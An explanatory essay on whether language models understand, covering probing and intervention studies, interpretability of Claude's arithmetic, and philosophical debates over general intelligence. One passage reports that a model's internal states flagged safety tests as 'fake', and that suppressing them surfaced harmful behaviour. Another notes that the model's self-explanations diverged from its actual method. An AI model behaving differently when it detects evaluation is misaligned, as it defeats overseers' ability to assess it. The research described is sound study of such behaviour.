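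GPT-6 Astra's three different counts of the same 106 rings are weaker evidence. They might mean that it doesn't understand counting, or that it can't keep track of so many small shapes in a picture. To find out, we could give it the rings' positions as a text list, and also a picture with only ten rings. If it counted correctly in both cases, the problem would be its vision. If it also gave three different totals for the list, even with room to number each item, it would be hard to argue that it understood counting, however much mathematics it could do.

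Tests like these can rule out one shortcut at a time. A model that passes all of them might still rely on a shortcut nobody has thought of. Examining how the model produces its answers is another way to look for such shortcuts.

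## What the insides of neural networks show about understanding

Blockhead's answers are all sensible, so we can only tell what is wrong with it by looking at how it produces them. A real language model might rely on smaller shortcuts than Blockhead's table, such as stored passages and statistics about which words tend to follow which. Researchers can look for these shortcuts because they can record and change every number inside a network while it runs, though the main difficulty is working out what the numbers represent.

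### Reading information out and changing it

As a network processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a small separate program trained to predict a fact from these numbers, such as whether a door in a story is open. If the probe is usually right about new stories, the activations carry information about the door.

But the network may not use that information. We can judge a car's speed from the sound of its engine, but muffling the sound wouldn't slow the car down. A powerful probe may also work out the state of the door itself from traces of the original sentences. So researchers then try an *intervention*. They change the activations until the probe's output is "closed", then let the network continue the text. If it now writes that a character has to open the door, the information helped control what it wrote.

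### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment of this kind, which used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of other discs, which keep changing.

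Li and colleagues trained a small language model to continue lists of Othello moves, treating each playable square as a word. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and another from about 110,000 championship games. They gave neither network the rules or any information about the board. In new games, the first network's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To test whether the network had merely memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four opening moves. In games it had never seen, this copy chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

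They then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. A probe that always guessed "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The simplest kind, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, was wrong at least 20% of the time. A slightly more complex kind was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. On an untrained network, that kind was wrong 26% of the time. The comparison with an untrained network matters because even random weights pass on some information about the moves.

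The simple probes did badly partly because they were trained to detect whether a disc was black. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that they work well when trained to detect whether it belongs to the player about to move. So a probe can fail because the network represents the same facts in different categories from the ones researchers chose.

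Li and colleagues chose a square, such as E6, and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed from a white disc to a black one. Changing one layer was not enough, because later layers partly reversed the change using information about the earlier moves. Changing the last five of the eight layers worked best. They then compared the network's highest-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made 0.12 mistakes on average, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. On 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the intervention reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

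A stored list of games would not include an impossible board, so the network must work out its moves from something that functions like a board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models also learned the layout of the board from moves. However, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites later work that found the network's model of the board fragmented, and warns that probes can make such models look sounder than they are.

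### Good directions from an incoherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a network can be nearly perfect at choosing legal next moves without keeping track of anything. Their example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and may choose any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

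Their own tests use longer sequences. Suppose two routes through a city end at the same corner, and the destination is the same. Any directions that work after one route also work after the other, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same directions in both cases. The researchers can check this from the network's output alone.

They trained networks on compass directions for journeys across Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network, trained on shortest routes, gave the true shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time, and a probe could identify the current intersection from its activations 91% of the time. But it scored only 10% on the test with two routes to the same corner, while a network trained on random walks scored 50%.

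The researchers also drew the map that the second network's directions implied. It had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To test whether the network could have a correct map and just make occasional errors, they added errors to correct directions at the network's error rate and drew the map those implied. It looked much more like Manhattan.

Finally, they sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with another legal one, as if the driver had met a detour. These are the shares of journeys that the networks still completed with valid directions:

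| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The first network could plan routes only under the conditions in which it had learned to. The second coped well despite its incoherent map, probably because random walks had given it practice at continuing from unusual places. So an incoherent map does not always make a network fragile.

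Training data made a similar difference in Othello. Vafa and colleagues ran their tests on the networks that Li and colleagues had trained. The network trained on random games passed almost perfectly, but the one trained on championship games scored 0% on recognising that two openings led to the same board. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the moves with other legal ones, the championship network finished only 5% of games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the other network. Probes had read the board from the championship network with an error rate of about 9%, but that result did little to predict these failures.

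Large language models were inconsistent too. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues fixed the answer. The researchers then gave it two different sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible. In 79% of cases, it accepted a further clue after one set but rejected the same clue after the other. Newer models may do better.

### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

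Johannes Kepler could predict planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton explained those orbits with a law of gravity, which he could also use to answer other questions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's law.

They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. In five samples of solar systems, they found five different formulas. One was

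$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)),$$

in which distance makes no difference at all. A simpler program that started from the true masses and positions recovered Newton's law every time.

A planet's orbit barely depends on the planet's own mass, so the network may have had little chance of learning that mass from positions. Vafa and colleagues therefore also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and gave it two of the true forces in each system it had to extend. The formula for its answers was $m_1/e^r$, which correctly makes the force weaken with distance but leaves out one of the masses.

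These results show that the network did not use Newton's law when applying what it had learned to a new task. They don't show that it predicted orbits badly or by chance, since Kepler also predicted them without using a force. Training rewards a network only for predicting what comes next, so it may learn only what that requires. Vafa and colleagues found the same thing when they trained Othello networks further to report the whole board. The reported board was often wrong, but it frequently had the same legal moves as the real one.

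Researchers have several tests for whether a network has a model of the world, and the same network can pass one and fail another. According to *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), there is no agreed standard.

### How Claude adds two numbers

Othello networks are tiny compared with chatbot models. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied one such model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. They built a more readable copy of it from 30 million *features*, patterns of activity that often correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or rhyming. They traced how features influenced each other on a given prompt, then checked their findings by changing those features in the original model.

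Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The tracing suggested that it activated features for Texas and then combined them with features for capitals, while also using a more direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which a stored link between "Dallas" and "Austin" could not produce.

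Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the answer at roughly 92. Another uses only the last digits, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The two paths then combine to give 95. The model does not work from right to left and carry a 1, as children learn to do.

This method works because numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so the estimate only has to be less than 5 away from the true answer. Here, 92 is close enough to rule out 85 and 105. The method also needs far less storage than a table of sums, because there are 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99 but only 100 pairs of last digits. The model still looks something up, as does a person who has memorized that 6 plus 9 is 15.

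Other models may do something similar. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a curve like a spiral staircase. If the staircase makes one turn every ten steps, a step's height gives the number's size and the direction it faces gives the last digit. The models add by combining the two numbers' positions, much as moving a clock hand forward 6 hours from 9 brings it to 3.

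When someone asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, its answer was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is a correct way to add the numbers, but the model had used a different one. It probably learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, and separately developed its own method during training without anyone describing it.

A model's account of how it reached an answer is therefore weak evidence about how it did so. The model may still understand addition, and its account need not be a lie, since people also give textbook explanations for sums they did by a quicker method. We should be equally careful when a chatbot says that it understands a question, or that it is only a program and understands nothing, because it was trained on many sentences of both kinds. Searle could appeal to his own experience when he said he understood no Chinese.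 To treat a chatbot's statement in the same way, we would first need evidence that the statement depends on the states it describes.

Lindsey and colleagues say their methods gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Their examples show that these mechanisms exist in one model, but not how common they are.

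### Three levels of understanding

Philosophers often describe understanding as a grasp of how things are connected. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use this idea to distinguish three levels of understanding, according to what a network connects.

At the first level, *conceptual understanding*, a network connects different appearances of the same thing. The main example is a feature that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responds to many descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages, and to photographs of it, and it reaches its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it *was* the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature can affect what the model says.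 But the feature never reaches that level in normal use, so the experiment is weaker evidence of its ordinary role than a change within the usual range would be.

The second level is *state-of-the-world understanding*, which connects concepts to form facts. The concept of the bridge does not include its being in San Francisco, so the network has to store that fact as a link. Beckmann and Queloz describe how a layer can do this with weights that activate "in San Francisco" whenever the bridge feature is active, and they cite interventions that locate most of this recall in one type of layer. This level also includes tracking facts that change, as the Othello network does with the discs.

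At the third level, *principled understanding*, a network replaces many separate facts with a rule that connects them. The evidence comes from grokking. For a long time, the network gets only its training examples right, apparently by memorising them. Then it fairly suddenly starts to solve new ones. By some measures it also becomes simpler as this happens, as we would expect if one short rule had replaced many memorised answers.

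Beckmann and Queloz argue that the same language model uses rules for some tasks and crude shortcuts for others, often side by side. They therefore do not place language models as a whole at any of these levels, and say we should ask which mechanism produces a particular answer. The other experiments fit this view well. The orbit network applied no single law, so it did not reach the third level for gravity. Claude's method of addition comes closer, since it uses a small table that covers every pair of last digits and a rule for combining the result with an estimate.

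The scheme's value depends on its definition of understanding. Someone who thinks that understanding must be conscious, or requires contact with real bridges, can accept every finding and still deny that the model understands. There are also doubts about the method used to find such features. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that it sometimes picks up statistical artefacts or splits one feature into several.

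### Reading out beliefs

Finding a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge doesn't show what a model believes about the bridge. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" involve the same concepts but have different meanings, and a person can believe, hope or merely suppose either one. Philosophers call believing, hoping and supposing *propositional attitudes*, because each is an attitude to a proposition, which is something that can be true or false.

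In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers proposes that researchers try to identify the beliefs, desires and other propositional attitudes of AI systems. He calls the goal *thought logging*. A thought logger would take a full description of what a system is computing, and perhaps of its surroundings, and keep an up-to-date list of all its attitudes. Better versions would also record the mechanism behind each attitude. We can do this only partly for people, mostly from what they say and do.

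A thought log of the Othello network might read "E6 is white" before the intervention and "E6 is black" after it. These entries would be reasonable, because we could use them to correctly predict which moves the network will rank highest. But writing the log requires interpretation as well as raw data. Someone has to decide what makes a state a belief and not just a trace of past input, and whether it is about a square on a board or only about which moves may come next. Interpretationists, functionalists and Searle would decide differently, so they would write different logs for the same network.

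### Words that a model is ready to use

Anthropic's researchers took a step in this direction in July 2026 with *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for states inside Claude models that make a particular word more likely, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer $\ell$ they calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

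Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activations in that layer at word $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is those in the last layer at the same word or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first alters the second, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying a layer's activations by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words that the model is generally disposed to output in that state. Averaging removes effects specific to one context.

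When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. But its middle layers contained "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the question nor the answer. In other cases, the method found words for a bug in code the model was reading, or for the function of a protein when the model had seen only its sequence.

The researchers then suppressed the states the method had found. The model could still write fluently and draw many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. The researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better in the same situations without an interruption, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Suppressing the states this training had added removed most of the improvement.

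These experiments suggest that a model partly reasons with the same states it uses to report what it is thinking. If so, some of its reports could be better evidence than its account of addition was. The paper describes these states as a small part of the model's processing, most of which it can't put into words, and the two paths for addition may belong to that larger part. Researchers would have to check each kind of report separately.

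A model's answers in a behavioural test may depend partly on whether it recognises the test. When the model was taking a safety test, the states sometimes included words such as "fake" and "fictional", and suppressing them could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown.

The method finds only concepts that match a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Anthropic was studying its own models, although *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open one. The researchers compare their results with a theory of how people have access to some of their thoughts, but they take no position on whether the models have any experiences. A state can be available for reasoning and speech whether or not it is consciously experienced.

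### Two reasons to discount the evidence

All this matters directly to a functionalist, but Searle and Dennett would both give it less weight, for opposite reasons.

Searle would regard any structure found inside a network as just more form. He could do the Othello network's arithmetic by hand, including the part that keeps track of E6, without knowing that he was playing a game. Only the researchers, who know what the numbers correspond to, can describe them as a black disc. Their description correctly predicted the network's moves on 1,000 impossible boards, which other labels for the same numbers would not have done, so it is not arbitrary. Searle could accept this and still say that the network contains a useful pattern that means nothing to it. He would say the same of a network with a perfect map of Manhattan. His objection therefore rests entirely on the Chinese room argument, and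 no discovery about a network's internal structure could answer it.

For Dennett, a system doesn't need any particular structure to have beliefs. If we can reliably predict what an adding machine will do by assuming that it believes 36 plus 59 is 95, it doesn't matter whether the machine carries a 1 or combines an estimate with a last digit. Someone who assumed that the network trained on shortest routes knew the streets and wanted to reach its destination would have predicted its routes almost perfectly, until the first few detours. Because the predictions then fail, Dennett would credit the network with much less knowledge of Manhattan, without having to look inside. Looking inside can still help him, because it can suggest where such predictions will fail before anyone has tried them.

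## Whether a high general score supports attributing understanding

Behavioural tests and studies of a network's internal workings examine one subject at a time. A high general score seems to offer a quicker way to show understanding across many subjects. The argument is that people of ordinary intelligence understand many things, so a machine that reaches the human level of general intelligence must too.

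This argument has three premises: that general intelligence is a single quantity, that people and machines can have the same level of it, and that understanding accompanies it in machines as it does in people.

Among language models, a single level of intelligence is a fair approximation, because one number predicts most of their benchmark scores. Placing models and people on the same scale is harder to defend, since a person can beat a model on ARC-AGI and lose to it on GPQA. Ilić and Gignac mention that researchers have also found general factors in orangutans, dogs and deer. Each of these factors comes from differences within one species, so a dog's high rank among dogs does not by itself place it on a scale of people, and the same applies to a model's rank among models.

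Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, object to comparing the two because human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. But a single person can understand long division, so we can still ask whether a single machine does.

Even if a machine and a person have the same level of general intelligence, we still need a reason to think that the machine also understands. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters…*, Pinker compares the general factor in human test scores to horsepower, a meaningful number that doesn't explain how a car moves. Someone who had only seen petrol cars might conclude that a 200-horsepower electric car burns petrol, because every other car that powerful does. Inferring understanding from a machine's score is the same mistake, unless the machine gets its score from whatever makes people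 understand.

Dhar and colleagues use "realism" to mean the assumption that a system does well *because* it has an underlying property called intelligence. They argue that we can measure how generally a system performs without assuming this. But inferring that a system understands from its level of general performance requires a similar assumption.

### Differences between people and mechanisms within them

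Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The theoretical status of latent variables*, explain that a factor describes how test-takers differ and need not exist as a mechanism inside any of them. Test scores alone therefore can't support the assumption that such a mechanism exists.

In one thought experiment, Einstein takes an intelligence test that asks him to continue 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in memory, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. These steps involve perception, memory and insight. General intelligence isn't one of the steps, because the term describes how Einstein differs from other people.

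A change in one person's height has the same effect as a difference in height between two people. If we give Einstein platform shoes, he can reach the same shelf as a taller man. Nobody has shown that intelligence works like this. Borsboom and his co-authors cite simulations in which some people's abilities depended on one factor and others' on several. A statistical model with only one or two factors still fitted the differences between these people very well.

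A position on a factor is also relative. *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) describes John, who scores 1 on a general factor with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This means only that he scores higher than 84% of the population. We could lower his score to 0 by damaging his brain, or by leaving him unchanged and raising everyone else by one point. Similarly, a language model with fixed weights falls relative to the average when companies release better ones, although it understands no less than before. Epoch AI prevents most of this drift by fixing its scale to two named models, but a score still only places a model relative to those two.

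Borsboom wrote this in reply to Weinberger, who had argued that if intelligence causes differences in scores, changing at least one person's intelligence must change that person's scores. Borsboom denies that this follows. Vincenzo Nibali wore the yellow jersey in the 2014 Tour de France because he finished first, but he could have lost it without riding any differently if somebody else had ridden faster. Borsboom finds a purely comparative reading of intelligence unsatisfying, but he argues that scores are compatible with it and so can't establish a common mechanism. Researchers have to look for one inside individual systems, and the experiments that trained or damaged single networks found many partly overlapping abilities.

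Two models can have the same score for different reasons. Suppose one stores the answers to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and another works them out from an estimate and the last digits. Both get full marks on a test of these sums, so the test adds the same amount to each model's total score. But the first model has no stored answer for the sum of two three-digit numbers.

*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports a less extreme case with real networks. In each of 20 pairs, the two networks had different training histories and then received the same training for 10,000 steps. Their average accuracies were then 98.60% and 98.48%, but their internal representations still differed, and they gave different answers to 2.74% of the examples. If they had never made an error on the same example, they would have disagreed on 2.91%, so at most about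 an eighth of either network's errors were on examples the other also got wrong. Networks with nearly equal scores can therefore have almost entirely different weaknesses, though this doesn't show that one network understood more than the other.

### The case that machines have reached the human level

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. Erika Johnson, describing the article for their university, says they look for breadth (abilities in many fields) and depth (strong performance within each). They don't require perfection or a humanlike design, since no person can do everything and the brain is only one way to build a mind.

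Some researchers sort the evidence for general intelligence into three tiers. A system reaches the lowest by reading, writing and conversing adequately, and the next by winning olympiad gold medals and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people make. They conclude that leading models have reached the lower two tiers, and that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

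Chen and his co-authors don't rely on a single score. In passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but they think clear cases are enough, such as people on one side and pocket calculators on the other. They point out that when we judge whether other people understand, "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving" rather than by looking inside their heads, and they want to judge machines the same way.

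Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had made a similar case by comparing language models to ENIAC, a computer completed in 1945 that was slow and unreliable but already general-purpose. The comparison separates generality from level of performance, because a system can do many kinds of task without doing them well.

Some replies to the *Nature* article question whether there is a human level of general intelligence to reach. *Turing cycles* (2026) complains that the article slides from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". Kenny Easwaran, in a comment on Daily Nous, notes that the article assumes people have general intelligence. If people only have a large collection of abilities suited to their lives, a machine could match many of them without reaching any general level. Daniel Story adds that the article begins with the ability to do almost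 all the cognitive tasks a person can do, but calls it bias when critics include tasks that need a body. As with any general score, whether a machine reaches the human level depends on which tasks are counted.

Other replies accept the behaviour but question whether it shows understanding. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, distinguishes what intelligence is from how we could tell that something has it, much as Searle did in answering the other-minds reply.

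Tim Maudlin argues on Daily Nous that the same behaviour can be weaker evidence when it comes from a machine. Shoppers can recognise fruit at a glance, but they should look more closely if they know people have been making convincing imitations. We know that other people have brains like ours, so when they behave as we do, they probably do it in a similar way. With a machine, we have to consider other explanations.

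This seems right, and it rebuts the charge that a different standard for machines must be prejudice. But Maudlin also cites language models as proof that an unintelligent system can give good answers without an impossibly large lookup table. To use them as proof, he must first establish that they are unintelligent.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, offer evidence that similar answers can come from different processes. They describe a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The verdicts often matched, but when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently. Because the researchers found this difference in the models' behaviour, it supports testing other behaviour as well as the final verdict.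 It gives less support to the claim that behaviour can't tell us how a system judges.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, thinks that people and models are not comparable black boxes. We don't fully know how human minds work, but we do know that a language model comes from statistical training to predict tokens. In his view, this training explains the model's behaviour without any need for understanding, and we should attribute general intelligence only if the known mechanism can't fully account for what the system does.

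No system whose workings we fully understood could meet this condition. If neuroscientists explained every step in how people answer questions, people would fail it too. The training method also leaves much of the mechanism unexplained. For example, researchers had to trace Claude 3.5 Haiku's features to discover how it adds two numbers.

### Understanding by degrees

Dennett thought that understanding develops gradually, whereas both sides of this debate often write as if a system either understands or doesn't. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he pointed out that termites build elaborate mounds without any termite having a plan, and that Turing showed how a machine could do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. He called this "competence without comprehension".

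Dennett thought that comprehension is itself made of competences, not an extra ingredient that people have and termites lack, as his phrase "competence without comprehension" may suggest. Someone who understands chess can spot threats, explain a plan and see why a clever-looking move fails. Each of these abilities depends on simpler ones, down to neurons that understand nothing. Dennett says that the parts between the neurons and the whole person "sort of" understand.

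Daniel Dennett's *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013) gives the example of a small child who says, "Daddy is a doctor." She may know that doctors help sick people but not that they need training or that a man in a white coat could be an impostor. It would be odd to insist that she understands her sentence either fully or not at all.

Searle also accepted degrees of understanding, but he drew a sharp line between a little and none. Dennett distrusted such lines, and gave the origin of mammals as an example. There was a time when there were no mammals, yet the rule that every mammal has a mammal for a mother seems to imply that there have always been some. Accepting that no animal was clearly the first mammal resolves the contradiction. Understanding could likewise have developed without a first creature that understood.

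Dennett's view that understanding comes in degrees is a reply to anyone who thinks understanding must have appeared all at once, but it doesn't show that chatbots have any. A toy dog resembles a dog in several ways without being even partly a mammal, and Searle could say that a chatbot likewise resembles someone who understands without having even partial understanding. To credit a chatbot with partial understanding on Dennett's view, we have to show that it has some of the competences that make up understanding.

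Degrees of understanding also need not form a single scale. Suppose Ava knows that doctors treat the sick and that they need training, Ben knows only that they treat the sick, and Cal knows only that they need training. Ava understands the word "doctor" better than either boy, but neither boy understands it better than the other.

Such ties become common as the number of relevant abilities grows. If there are $n$ of them, and each child independently has a 50% chance of having each one, the probability that one of two children can do everything the other can is

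$$2\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^n - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n.$$

This is 72% with three abilities and only 11% with ten. Strong correlations between the abilities would raise these figures, just as correlations between benchmarks make it easier to rank models. But we can say that a system understands something partly, or better than it used to, without a number for how much it understands.

### One model and four verdicts

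A model could prove new theorems about prime numbers, yet say that no more books will fit on a bookshelf when a photograph shows obvious gaps. GPT-6 Astra's results come close to this. Such a model could have the same overall score as an average adult.

An interpretationist attributes understanding subject by subject, to the extent that doing so predicts what the model will do. If the model understands its theorem, we can predict that it will reject a false step and see which parts of the proof fail when we remove an assumption. If it does these things reliably, it understands that piece of mathematics. We can't predict its answers about the photograph by assuming that it knows how much room there is. But if it answers correctly when we type out the widths of the gaps and the books, it understands what fitting means and has trouble seeing. The overall score doesn't help us decide what the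 model understands, because a model with the opposite strengths could have the same score.

For Searle, no score is relevant once we know that a program produced it. On his view, neither the theorems nor the mistake about the shelf shows whether the model understands, since even a correct answer about the shelf would not have counted in its favour. Critics who cite both Searle and a chatbot's blunders are therefore making two separate arguments. A better model could remove the blunders without affecting Searle's argument.

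People who think understanding requires the right inner mechanism, as Block and Maudlin do, treat a score as evidence only if the wrong mechanisms would rarely produce it. They would ask whether the model adapted a stored proof or worked out how each step depended on the others. To test this, researchers could alter the model's internal representation of one step and see whether the later steps changed to match. They could also train a probe to detect the gaps on the shelf from the model's internal activations. If the probe succeeded, the model might have represented the gaps but failed to use that information.

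Anyone who holds this position still has to specify which mechanisms qualify. Maudlin wants one suitably similar to ours, while a functionalist might accept a very different one that played the same role. A model that reliably proved theorems by a method very unlike ours could satisfy the functionalist but not Maudlin.

The remaining position is that broad competence is enough to attribute understanding. A popular version is the duck test, which says that if something swims and quacks like a duck, we should assume it probably is one. Language Log's *LLMs that quack like a duck* quotes the test from a letter about Christopher Summerfield's book *These Strange New Minds*. The letter's author replies that a thing that quacks could be anything. That is a good reason to test more than one behavior, so defenders of this position care about breadth. Chen and his co-authors come close to this position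 when they write that having a model of the world requires only being able to answer questions about what would happen if things were different.

On this view, a high score matters if it reflects performance across many fields, and misreading one photograph is the kind of gap people also have. But it isn't clear how to count such gaps. Difficulty with judging space, counting objects and following lines could be one weakness in vision or three separate weaknesses. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that finding the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered scene takes very complex processing, and that a concept of general intelligence without vision would leave out a large part of most people's thinking.

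Poor vision alone doesn't show that the model lacks understanding, since blind mathematicians understand plenty, including what it means for a book to fit on a shelf. But a blind mathematician knows that she can't see the gaps and won't confidently report that there are none. The model also fails to recognise that its vision is poor, and comparing it to a blind person doesn't excuse that failure.

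The overall score is most useful before anyone has tested the model on a particular subject. Because scores in different subjects correlate, a model with a high overall score will probably do well at organic chemistry, for example, and on every view except Searle's this makes it somewhat more likely to understand some chemistry. Once we have tested it thoroughly on chemistry, the overall score adds very little. The overall score can also mislead, since this model's was high but it could not judge the space on a bookshelf.
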